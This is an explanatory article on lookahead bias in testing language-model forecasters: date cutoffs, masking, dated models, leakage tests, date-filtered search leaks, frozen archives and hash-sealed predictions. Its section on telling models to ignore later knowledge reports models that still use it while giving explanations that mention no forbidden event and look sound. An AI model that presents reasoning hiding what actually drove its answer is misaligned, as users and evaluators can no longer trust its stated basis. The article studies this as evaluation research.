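A model's release date is a safer bound than its stated cutoff. Its parameters can't contain information about events after its release unless the developer changes them under the same name. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses the release date for this reason and avoids the term "cutoff" as too vague. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff may also be enough, but cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so the two rules increasingly give the same result. Neither rule keeps out later information if the model can search the web during the test.

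This remedy works, but it leaves little data to test on. Gao and colleagues had 91,357 news headlines from the twelve years before Llama's cutoff and 7,568 from the year after it. A fair comparison of several models has to use decisions made after the newest one's release. If the music service wants to test a model released in June, it can start with predictions made in July and, with a 30-day outcome window, get its first results in August.

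### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Many researchers instruct the model to use nothing from after a certain date so that they can use older events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 became known after the latest. The researchers told every model to use no knowledge from after 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both sets.

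The study used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for three models trained to reason at length. Asking for written reasoning didn't remove these gaps, which were then 0.067 and 0.097.

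In 98.8% of cases, the reasoning models' explanations did not mention anything after the date. Some answers did, including one from Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the ordinary models. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified.

The size of the gap is uncertain, since it is 0.13 in another table in the paper. The design is also weak because even a model that obeyed perfectly should do worse on the late questions, since it would know less about their background. The early questions were resolved at most about 16 months after the pretended date, and the late ones more than two years after it. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they had not been asked to ignore what they had learned in the past two years.

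Comparing models on identical questions avoids this problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both (0.21 against 0.23). This is only one pair of models, but the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference.

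The gap was also larger for geopolitics (0.111) than for business (0.010), and Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events are harder for a model to suppress. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow the instruction better, but in this study the reasoning models, which forecast well on new questions, followed it worse.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found an even clearer failure in GPT-4o. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would be above or below its long-run average. It was right 97.6% of the time before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only five of those.

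Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at Russia's central bank, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the actual outcomes. The model receives three figures on the American economy (the Federal Reserve's interest rate, growth and inflation) and forecasts one of them a year ahead. The prompt tells the model not to use any knowledge from after a date three years before the forecast. Two versions of the prompt contain the same figures, but one gives the true date, such as 15 May 2005, and the other gives 15 February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, it relies only on the figures, so its forecasts should be the same for both dates.

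The economists collected 100 forecasts of each kind for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 from three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the models passed for any of the three figures. The two kinds of forecast differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. The models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession when given the true date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation when given a date in 2030. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often mentioned no forbidden event and would have seemed sound to anyone who hadn't seen the other version.

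A model can fail this test without using information from after the forecast date. It may instead have used events between 2005 and 2008, which the prompt ruled out but any forecaster in November 2008 would have known about. A second test therefore moves the cutoff for permitted knowledge up to the forecast date. All three models failed that too, but perhaps because they legitimately knew the background to 2008 and had none for 2030. A model may also react to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev forbade only knowledge from after August 2025 and varied the date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than in the main test, although some of Qwen3's varied with the season. The researchers warn that a model that passes may still have used later information.

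One of Qwen3's forecasts, dated August 2008, referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which is clearer evidence that the model used knowledge of later events.

### Hiding names and dates

If the model can't identify the company or person in a text, it should have nothing to recall. Researchers therefore replace names, places, numbers and dates with placeholders such as "firm x" and "time x". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how well this works on earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss the latest quarter with investors. From one masked transcript, GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The text still mentioned a retail division, design centres and a large order that the company had partly held back at the customer's request. These details may have been enough to identify the company.

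GPT-4o identified the company from every masked earnings call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and from more than 82% of the calls by each of the seven largest technology companies. For Apple, it also found the correct quarter and year in 92% of cases. These companies are among the most written about, and other researchers have found companies harder to identify from short headlines than from long transcripts. But a model's failure to name the company doesn't prove that masking worked, because a different prompt might have succeeded.

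Masking can also remove information that a forecaster may legitimately use. One of the paper's examples is a headline about Instagram testing a new feature while the future of its rival TikTok was uncertain. With both names hidden, the reader can't tell whether the headline describes a dominant company exploiting a rival's trouble or two unknown start-ups. If a model does worse on masked text, the score doesn't show whether it could no longer recall the outcome or lacked useful context.

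Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose rewriting each headline as a general economic statement before masking it. GPT-4o then identified the original headlines much less often, especially their dates. Forecasts from the rewritten headlines were right about the direction of the share price 50.6% to 57.9% of the time, a far less striking but more believable result than 98%.

Masking may be almost unnecessary when predicting whether an ordinary subscriber will cancel a music service, since few people's cancellations appear in any training text. For public posts, masking may not be enough. If a model's training text includes a user's posts from both March and April, the model may still recognise the March posts with the name removed and continue with what the user wrote in April.

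### Training only on old text

A model trained only on text from before 2016 can't recall the events of 2016. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) lists four efforts to build such models: StoriesLM (2024), ChronoGPT (2025), DatedGPT (2026) and a Point-in-Time model (2026). Developers filter the training text by date, and some train a series of models, each with a later cutoff. A researcher can then pair each past decision with a model whose training text ends before it, much as economists pair each forecast with the statistics available when it was made.

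Dated models are less capable than models trained without a date limit. ChronoGPT has 1.5 billion parameters and DatedGPT has 1.3 billion. The Point-in-Time model is the largest of the dated models, with 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while the Llama model in the Kodak example has 70 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues, all three of whom helped to build DatedGPT, consider the dated models great for simple tasks but limited next to the leading ones. Training a leading model for every year of a test would cost far more than most researchers can afford.

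Dated models also depend on correct dates. Website owners often update a page without changing its publication date, so a filter for 2015 can admit a sentence from 2020. Tuning a model on present-day example conversations could also bring back knowledge that the filter removed. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, add that the training text must be free of survivorship bias. For instance, if archives mostly keep texts about companies that later succeeded, even a correctly dated collection would contain clues about which companies would succeed.

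### Testing for leaked knowledge

Researchers who have to use an ordinary model can test whether its memory affects their results by asking it to predict something that nobody could predict from the inputs. Sarkar and Vafa asked language models to predict the winners of elections from the candidates' biographies. If a model named the right winner in 70 of 100 very close races, guessing would do that well less than once in 20,000 tries. Provided the biographies don't favour either candidate, the model must have known some of the results.

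The test depends on the biographies containing no clue to who won. A biography may reveal that a candidate already holds the seat, which often helps a candidate win. Using close races reduces this problem because small accidents can decide them, but it can't rule out every clue. Sarkar and Vafa also found signs of leakage when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls. The models drew on knowledge of COVID-19 even when told to ignore the future.

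Most researchers want to predict things that are partly predictable, so they need a test that allows for real skill. Gao and colleagues start from a formula for a contaminated forecast. Let *m(X)* be the best forecast from the legitimate inputs *X*, and let ε be the shock, the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from them. The model's forecast is then

*forecast* = *m(X)* + γ · *L* · ε.

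*L* is how much of this particular outcome the model memorised, and γ is how much memorised outcomes influence its forecasts in general. Both range from 0 to 1. If either is zero, memorisation of the outcome does not affect the forecast.

Suppose a language model predicts what share of the music service's subscribers canceled in a past month. The legitimate forecast is 2%, but a rival launches unexpectedly and 3% cancel, so the shock is 1 percentage point. The table uses a γ of 0.5.

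| Memorised share *L* | Leaked part | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The expected squared error is the variance of the shock multiplied by (1 − γ*L*)². In the last row, the model appears to have predicted 40% of the effect of a launch that it had no legitimate way to predict.

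Researchers can't observe γ, but they can estimate *L* with the recall query from the Kodak example, which gives the model a name and a date and nothing else. The *lookahead propensity* is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down", in other words everything the model doesn't assign to "unknown". The researchers then check whether the model's forecasts predict the outcome better where this number is high. In a regression, they estimate

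*outcome* = β₁ · *forecast* + β₂ · *LAP* + β₃ · (*LAP* × *forecast*) + error,

where *LAP* is the lookahead propensity. Under the paper's assumptions, a positive β₃ means that memorised outcomes are leaking into the forecasts. The test reveals only that γ is above zero, not how large it is.

Gao and colleagues had Llama judge whether each headline from 2012 to 2023 was good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Where the model recalled nothing, a rating of good rather than neutral was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher the next day. They estimate that this difference would be about 0.30 points where recall was complete. The recall answers also predicted returns without any headline, which is strong evidence of memory because the query contains nothing else that could predict them.

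The same test gave a similar but weaker result for managers' decisions about how much their company invests. Llama used 106,994 earnings calls to predict spending on assets such as buildings and equipment two quarters later. A typical (one standard deviation) rise in recall strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12%, compared with 32% for share prices. The model's answers rarely indicated that it remembered the investment figures; its average lookahead propensity never exceeded 0.05 in any year, while for share prices it reached 0.88 in 2020.

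β₃ could also be positive because models remember dramatic, widely reported days best, and headlines may matter more for share prices on those days. Gao and colleagues point out that β₃ is no longer significant after the cutoff, as expected under their explanation. But by then the lookahead propensity was below 0.0001 for every headline, which left almost no variation from which to estimate β₃.

The recall query can also underestimate how much a model remembers. It offers "unknown" as an answer, so a model that tends to decline such questions would seem to have memorised nothing, even if the outcome affected its forecasts. The test is therefore better at detecting leakage than at ruling it out. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proposes comparing errors just before and just after the cutoff. This comparison doesn't depend on the model's answers about its own memory, but it needs enough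 decisions on both sides of the cutoff.

### Surveys and experiments that the model may have read about

Studies of human behaviour often use data released after a model's training cutoff to rule out leakage. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, used the 2021 wave of a long-running survey of American households. They described each person to GPT-4 in a few sentences about things such as age, job, state and family, and asked it to predict the person's hourly wage, or whether they owned their home, smoked or drank. The data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's stated cutoff of April 2023. The economists also interviewed current and former OpenAI employees, and concluded that the stated cutoff was probably reliable for the version they used.

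This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had seen the respondents' answers. But the new file recorded earlier behaviour, and by April 2023 the model's training data could have included two years of articles and statistics about home ownership, wages and drinking in 2021. The economists wanted to measure how much a model had already learned about people, so this material was part of what they were measuring. It would be leakage if someone presented the result as a forecast made in 2020.

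To match GPT-4, a conventional statistical model would need to be trained on at least 590 survey respondents for home ownership, at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for wages. For smoking, there was no clear evidence that GPT-4 beat a model trained on a single respondent. If GPT-4 had memorised the respondents' records, it would probably have done well on all four, so the uneven results suggest that it relied on general knowledge instead.

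A model asked to predict an experiment's result may already have read that result. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper in favour of simulating research subjects with language models, describes the largest test up to then, by Hewitt and colleagues in 2024. GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, and its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in those effects after an adjustment for measurement error. GPT-4 could have read a result only if someone had published or discussed it before the model's cutoff, so its accuracy on the unpublished experiments is much better evidence of foresight than the overall figure.

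Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama model on data from 160 experiments, and it outperformed existing models of human thinking. Researchers can test such a model on experiments left out of the fine-tuning data, but Llama's original training data may already have described those experiments. To rule that out, they need experiments from after Llama's release. Park and colleagues avoided most of this problem by interviewing 1,052 people and giving a language model the transcripts. The model predicted these people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Its training data is very unlikely to have included those answers, though it may have shown how Americans in general answer such surveys.

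A model may also recognise a famous experiment from its instructions. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2008 market experiment with 15 language models in place of people. Six participants predict the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and their predictions determine the price. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5%, so its theoretical value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. In the original experiment, people often drove the price far above that. The researchers kept the original instructions almost word for word. This makes the results comparable with the human ones, but it also gives a model trained on the 2008 paper the best chance of recognising the experiment.

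Some models settled on 60 and others produced bubbles. Neither outcome rules out recall, because the literature on the experiment contains both the theoretical value and the human bubbles. Changing the numbers would help. With a dividend of 2 and an interest rate of 4%, the theoretical value is 50, so a model that still settled on 60 would be recalling the original value. But a model could calculate the new value correctly and still recall that people in such markets produce bubbles. To exclude that too, researchers need a new design, ideally one they register before the next model exists.

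### Discarding the questions that the model got right

Discarding the old questions that a model answered both confidently and correctly, on the assumption that it remembered them, also discards its best real forecasts. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model memorised the answers to 200. Another 300 are easy for legitimate reasons, and the model answers them with 95% confidence and gets 285 right. It answers the other 500 with 60% confidence and gets 300 right.

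| Kind of question | Asked | Correct | Left after discarding | Correct among those left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 300 | 285 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 515 | 300 |

On the 800 questions it hadn't memorised, the model got 585 right, so its real accuracy is 73%. The full test gives 78.5%, which is too high, and the reduced test gives 58%, which is much too low. The reduced test also makes the model look extremely overconfident, because the only confident answers left are the 15 it got wrong. And it wouldn't detect partial leakage, such as a faint memory that raises a forecast from 50% to 65%.

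The shortcut fails because it uses the outcomes to choose which questions count, which is the selection path again. A better filter runs the recall query first, with only the name and date, and discards every question for which the model states an outcome, whether or not that outcome is correct. In the example, a perfect recall query would remove only the 200 memorised questions and leave the correct score of 73%. A real query would miss some of them. It would also remove mostly famous cases, so the score would measure the model's skill on obscure ones.

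## Can an old decision be replayed as if nobody knew the outcome?

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about choices that nobody has made yet, then wait. The wait can last months, and each test can be run only once. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems from language models, points out that a team that changes its prompt cannot rerun last quarter's live test. Most researchers therefore run backtests, in which they replay old questions from a chosen past date and score the answers at once.

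Many of these systems research each question on the web, so a faithful replay has to reproduce the pages that existed on the chosen date, the order in which a search engine would have listed them, and the questions people would have asked without knowing the answers.

### Scoring one forecast

Researchers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score. With *p_i* for the probability of "yes" on question *i* and *y_i* for the outcome (1 or 0), the average over *N* questions is

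*Brier score* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*p_i* − *y_i*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues replayed a question about Nigeria's university lecturers. In October 2025 the lecturers' union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and the question was whether it would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of the year. The language model Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent that searched for and read pages by itself, gave a probability of 72%, mainly because the union's president had promised "no going back". The researchers' own more elaborate system gave 30%, partly because negotiators had already made progress on five of the seven demands. The union declared no such strike, so the squared error was (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52 for the first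 forecast and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 for the second.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. But scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. As Paleka and colleagues explain, a forecaster who only knows how often an event happens scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time.

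### What a date filter lets through

Many researchers have tried to recreate the web as it was on a past date by limiting a search engine to pages from before that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this method with 393 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, which the researchers ran through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

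A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page alongside the question, the correct answer and the cutoff date. It scored the page from 0 (no later information, or none that matters) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each level.

| At least one page with | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later information on the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
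| A weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained something from after the cutoff. On Google the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to collect updates.

Two people also labelled 134 of the pages. They agreed with the model on 76%, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same. The model gave 23 of these pages a 4. The two people gave 18 of those a 4 and the other five a 3, so some of the "answers" in the last row may only be strong evidence. One misjudged page in a hundred is enough to move a question up a row, so the shares in the table are less certain than the agreement on single pages suggests.

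El Lahib and colleagues then measured how the leaks affected forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training data ended, and varied the pages it could read. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that scored 3 or 4 (the paper's summary gives 0.10). A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of 51% would score about 0.24, and one who always gave it 67% would score about 0.11.

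The result was slightly worse, at 0.129, with only the pages that scored 4. The researchers think the extra pages helped the model avoid misreading a single snippet.

The drop from 0.24 to 0.10 is close to a worst case. The researchers chose these 93 questions because Google had returned a page with the answer, and in the leaky condition the model read only about five pages per question, without the 70 or so clean pages that a real search would also have returned. The same model also judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way both times.

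### How an old page acquires new information

One Metaculus question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter let through a missile-test database that first appeared in 2017, but the database's owners had kept adding launches up to 2023.

A page can also leak later information when its main text hasn't changed. For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 with a box of related stories, one of which described a launch in December 2023.

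Researchers sometimes check the date printed on the page as a second safeguard, but that date can be wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, a search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, even though its text included Finland joining in 2023.

A page can reveal an outcome by leaving something out. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no. El Lahib and colleagues never scored such a page above 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement.

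Removing the leaky pages after the search can itself introduce bias. Suppose a newspaper predicted in October that the Nigerian lecturers would strike, and in December an editor added a line about their new pay agreement. A filter that removes the page because of that line also removes a wrong prediction that might have misled a forecaster in October. Paleka and colleagues warn that this makes a system look more capable than it is.

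A filter that is given the answer can also remove too much. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) criticises the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* for withholding a forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though the forecast had appeared two days before the announcement. In the paper's own benchmark, FABench, the language model that screens live web pages is given neither the question nor the answer. It checks only whether the text was public before the cutoff, and withholds the whole page if it can't tell. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. A second screening of 3,087 pages, with more careful reasoning, found information from after the cutoff in 14 that the first had let through.

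### Old pages in today's order

A search can leak later information even if every page is genuine and unchanged. When someone limits a Google search to pages from 2022, Google still ranks them with its current system, which may favour pages that later events made important.

Suppose 200 articles from March discuss a rival's plan to launch a music service, and half of them predict that it will succeed. The service succeeds in April, and over the next few months other websites link mostly to the articles that were right. A search in June limited to articles from March might then return nine optimistic articles in its top ten, whereas a reader searching in March would have found about five. The ranking reflects the April outcome even though all ten articles date from March.

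Paleka and colleagues collected examples of searches that seem to show this effect.

| Search and date limit | What came back | What they conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "jan 6", before 2020 | First result: a wrongly dated page with later information | The date filter failed, which is visible on the page |
| "jan 6", before 2020 | Second result: an article on how the Electoral College works | The events at the US Capitol in January 2021 linked the date to this subject |
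| "wuhan", before December 2018 | Prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology | The debate over the origin of COVID-19 raised them |
| "October 7", before 2022 | Prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East | The war that began on that date in 2023 raised them |

Only the first row shows a leak directly. The other three are inferences, which Paleka and colleagues present as strong hypotheses because they had no copy of the rankings from before those events. An article about the Electoral College, for example, could have ranked well for "jan 6" in 2019 too, because Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January after most presidential elections. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues also searched for "June 18" with the same limit as for "October 7". They got general pages about the date that did not mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on 18 June 1815. This suggests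 that recent events affect the ranking more than old ones do, but it is a single comparison.

Filtering pages can't correct their order. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-counting formula or an older language model, though either may find worse pages. FABench's stored archive uses such a formula, BM25, which favours pages where the search words appear often and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Wang and colleagues measure how rare each word is using only pages from before the cutoff, so later events can't affect the order.

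### Questions that survive because they are settled

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher who replays the question in 2025 can use it only because the answer is already known, and before 2026 the only answer anyone could know is "no". A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can therefore infer the answer without knowing anything about the queen's health.

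Questions with a distant deadline can also reveal that the answer is "yes". One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036, so the question could be in the dataset only if the answer was "yes". The music service's unfinished 30-day windows had the same problem, because only a cancellation can be confirmed before the window ends.

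Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset with the Sudan question had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. To avoid this problem, researchers should keep a question only if they could have confirmed its answer by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be true.

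Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. A third dataset, which a language model generated from daily news, includes the question of whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of that question unless the body had been found. A forecaster who knows how the dataset was made should therefore lean towards "yes", even though such a specific event is extremely unlikely in advance.

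Paleka and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by training a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in this dataset and testing it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same kind of model got 55% and 59%. The news dataset included altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but these didn't remove the shortcuts.

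FABench avoids much of this bias by taking events from calendars, news and betting markets that were already public on the chosen date. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets that threshold from earlier figures, so nobody can adjust it to the outcome. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible.

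### Storing the pages in advance

The most direct way to recreate the old web is to copy it before the outcome occurs. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company does this. When it poses a question, its agents research the subject as widely as they can and store everything they find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Later agents can search only that collection, so they don't see changes made to a page afterward or new headlines displayed beside it.

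The current edition of the company's benchmark, Bench to the Future, has 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*. Liptay and colleagues describe the previous edition, which had 1,417. They used it to repeat an old forecast with a new model. With the same research notes and prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro had a Brier score of 0.138 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.129. The researchers could not have made that comparison months later with a live test.

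Freezing the pages doesn't solve the ranking problem. FutureSearch's system still sends each search to Google and then removes every result that isn't in its collection, so the remaining pages appear in today's order. FutureSearch acknowledges this, according to El Lahib and colleagues.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.3 million public Reddit posts and comments, written in 20 forums between January 2024 and January 2026 and taken from an existing archive of monthly copies. Its questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Each market has a cutoff *t₀*, the day before it closes or 31 January 2026, whichever is earlier. Whenever a model searches the archive or opens a post, a thread or an author's history, the database returns only documents created before *t₀*.

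Nine open-weight models forecast 216 markets, both from memory alone and after up to three rounds of searching the archive. The researchers ran everything five times and averaged the results. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Correct, memory → archive | Brier score, memory → archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% → 72.8% | 0.234 → 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.5% → 71.1% | 0.214 → 0.184 |
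| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% → 60.0% | 0.250 → 0.230 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.7% → 51.2% | 0.256 → 0.318 |

The archive improved the Brier score of every model except R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama-3.1-8B improved even though it made more mistakes with the archive, because it was less confident in them. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is 0.30 at 55% confidence and 0.90 at 95%.

The archive improved predictions most for sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand. It hurt them most in entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a song would top the American charts that week. Most songs don't, so a model without the archive was usually correct in predicting no. When the model was also given posts by excited fans from the archive, it switched its prediction to yes.

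Some of the improvement may come from outcomes that were already public. A market can stay open after its event has happened, and Ye and colleagues write that in subjects such as sports, an agent with the right thread "can read the answer back". They reran two of the models with cutoffs as early as a quarter of the way through each market's life. The archive still helped both models about as much, which suggests that outcomes that were already public explain little of their improvement.

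A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the markets knowing the outcomes. From 3,427 markets that had ended in yes or no, they kept those for which a language model found strong evidence in the archive for the winning side, then balanced the yes and no answers. Suppose the archive leans clearly one way on 1,000 markets and points to the correct outcome on 600 of them. If the researchers keep only those 600, a model that follows the archive scores 100% instead of 60%. The real models scored far below 100%, but the selection still favours using the archive over relying on memory, so the gains in the table are probably larger than they would be for markets in general. The judge in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a similar system, checks whether the stored articles would be enough for a competent forecaster. Its instructions include the question and the articles but not the outcome.

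Hindcast also records the betting price at *t₀* as a human forecast from the same moment, but its results tables compare the models only with the outcomes. FABench does compare its agents with the market, on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. The best three agents scored slightly better than the market, but with so few questions the difference could easily be luck.

### What a frozen archive leaves open

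Hindcast applies its cutoff to a post's creation time, so later edits can get through unless the archive also copied the text before the cutoff. Suppose a user writes a post on 3 March and adds "Update: it's official" on 12 March, and the archive copies it on 20 March. A replay with a cutoff of 10 March would include the update. Ye and colleagues state that the archive copied posts as people wrote them, which would prevent this. But they also dropped every document with a vote score below 5, and a new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so at least the vote counts must have been collected later. If some of those votes came after the cutoff, posts that turned out to be right may have been more likely to stay in the archive.

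FABench's news archive includes only pages captured before the cutoff, so none can contain an edit made after it. A point-in-time snapshot similarly filters data by when it was recorded.

Someone also has to decide what to store. Hindcast's forums are mostly in English and contain little about regional politics, and FutureSearch's collections hold only what its agents searched for. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of those questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers can't tell whether the agent judged badly, the outcome was surprising, or the decisive page was missing from the collection. FABench reduces the risk of missing pages by adding screened results from the live web, but it then depends on the screening to keep out later information.

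An agent that can run its own programs may also get information from outside the archive. *FutureSim* (2026), which releases news articles to agents day by day, therefore blocks web search, download commands and access to files outside the permitted folders.

An archive can't remove what a model learned in training. All nine models in Hindcast are older than the markets, so they can't have learned the outcomes. But Liptay and colleagues found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, appeared to use later knowledge on their questions from October 2025, even though the stored pages contained none. Its training data run to January 2026. Most of the models in FABench also came out after its cutoff of 1 July 2026. Wang and colleagues argue that none of them knew the outcomes, because the best had a Brier score of about 0.20 without any pages, not far below the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. That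 score rules out widespread recall, but a model could still have remembered a few of the 287 answers.

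## What does a prediction sealed before the choice prove?

A live test avoids the problems of replaying old decisions, but a company that presents a correct prediction in May has to convince outsiders that it made the prediction in March. It can do so by sealing the prediction before the person chooses. If the seal is sound, nothing that became known after the prediction was sealed can have influenced it.

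### The procedure

Suppose the music service wants to show that it can predict which of 2,000 subscribers will cancel in April.

1. The service defines the choice, the people and the scoring rule. It lists the 2,000 accounts, counts any cancellation request made from 1 to 30 April, and chooses the Brier score. It also names a simple rival prediction, such as last year's cancellation rate for everyone.
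2. It freezes the model and its inputs by storing the program, its parameters and the data as they stood on 30 March at 18:00.
3. It runs the model and writes one probability for every account into a single file.
4. It adds a long random string to the file, computes a short fingerprint of the result, called a hash, and publishes only the hash.
5. A third party records the hash with the date and time, before 1 April begins.
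6. The subscribers choose. Neither they nor the staff who deal with them see the predictions.
7. In May the service opens the file. Outsiders recompute the hash, compare it with the published one, and score all 2,000 predictions.

The file has to identify the accounts. If it listed only "subscriber 1" to "subscriber 2,000", the service could decide in May which number belonged to whom. To protect its customers' privacy, the service can use codes and put the key in a part of the file that only an auditor sees.

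The rival prediction guards against scores that are high only because few people cancel. If 2% of people cancel each month, someone who predicts "stays" for ten randomly picked people will get all ten right 82% of the time, no matter how well the predictions are sealed.

### What a hash can establish

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the service could, it might prepare one file predicting "cancels" and another predicting "stays", publish the hash they share, and later reveal whichever file turned out to be right. Researchers have produced such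 pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is safe for a seal.

Without the random string, the hash could reveal the prediction. If the file contains only the word "cancels" or "stays", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. A file that predicts ten two-way choices has only 1,024 possible versions, and a laptop can check them all in less than a second. A subscriber who worked out the prediction could then deliberately do the opposite. A random string of 128 binary digits prevents this, because a guesser would have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for each possible answer. The service must keep the string secret until May and must not lose it, since nobody can check the file without it.

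A matching hash proves that the opened file is the one somebody hashed earlier, but not when they hashed it. Anyone who controls a computer can change its clock, so outsiders can't rely on the date of a hash that exists only in a researcher's own records. The date has to come from a third party with no stake in the result, such as a public registry or a time-stamping service that signs the hash together with the time.

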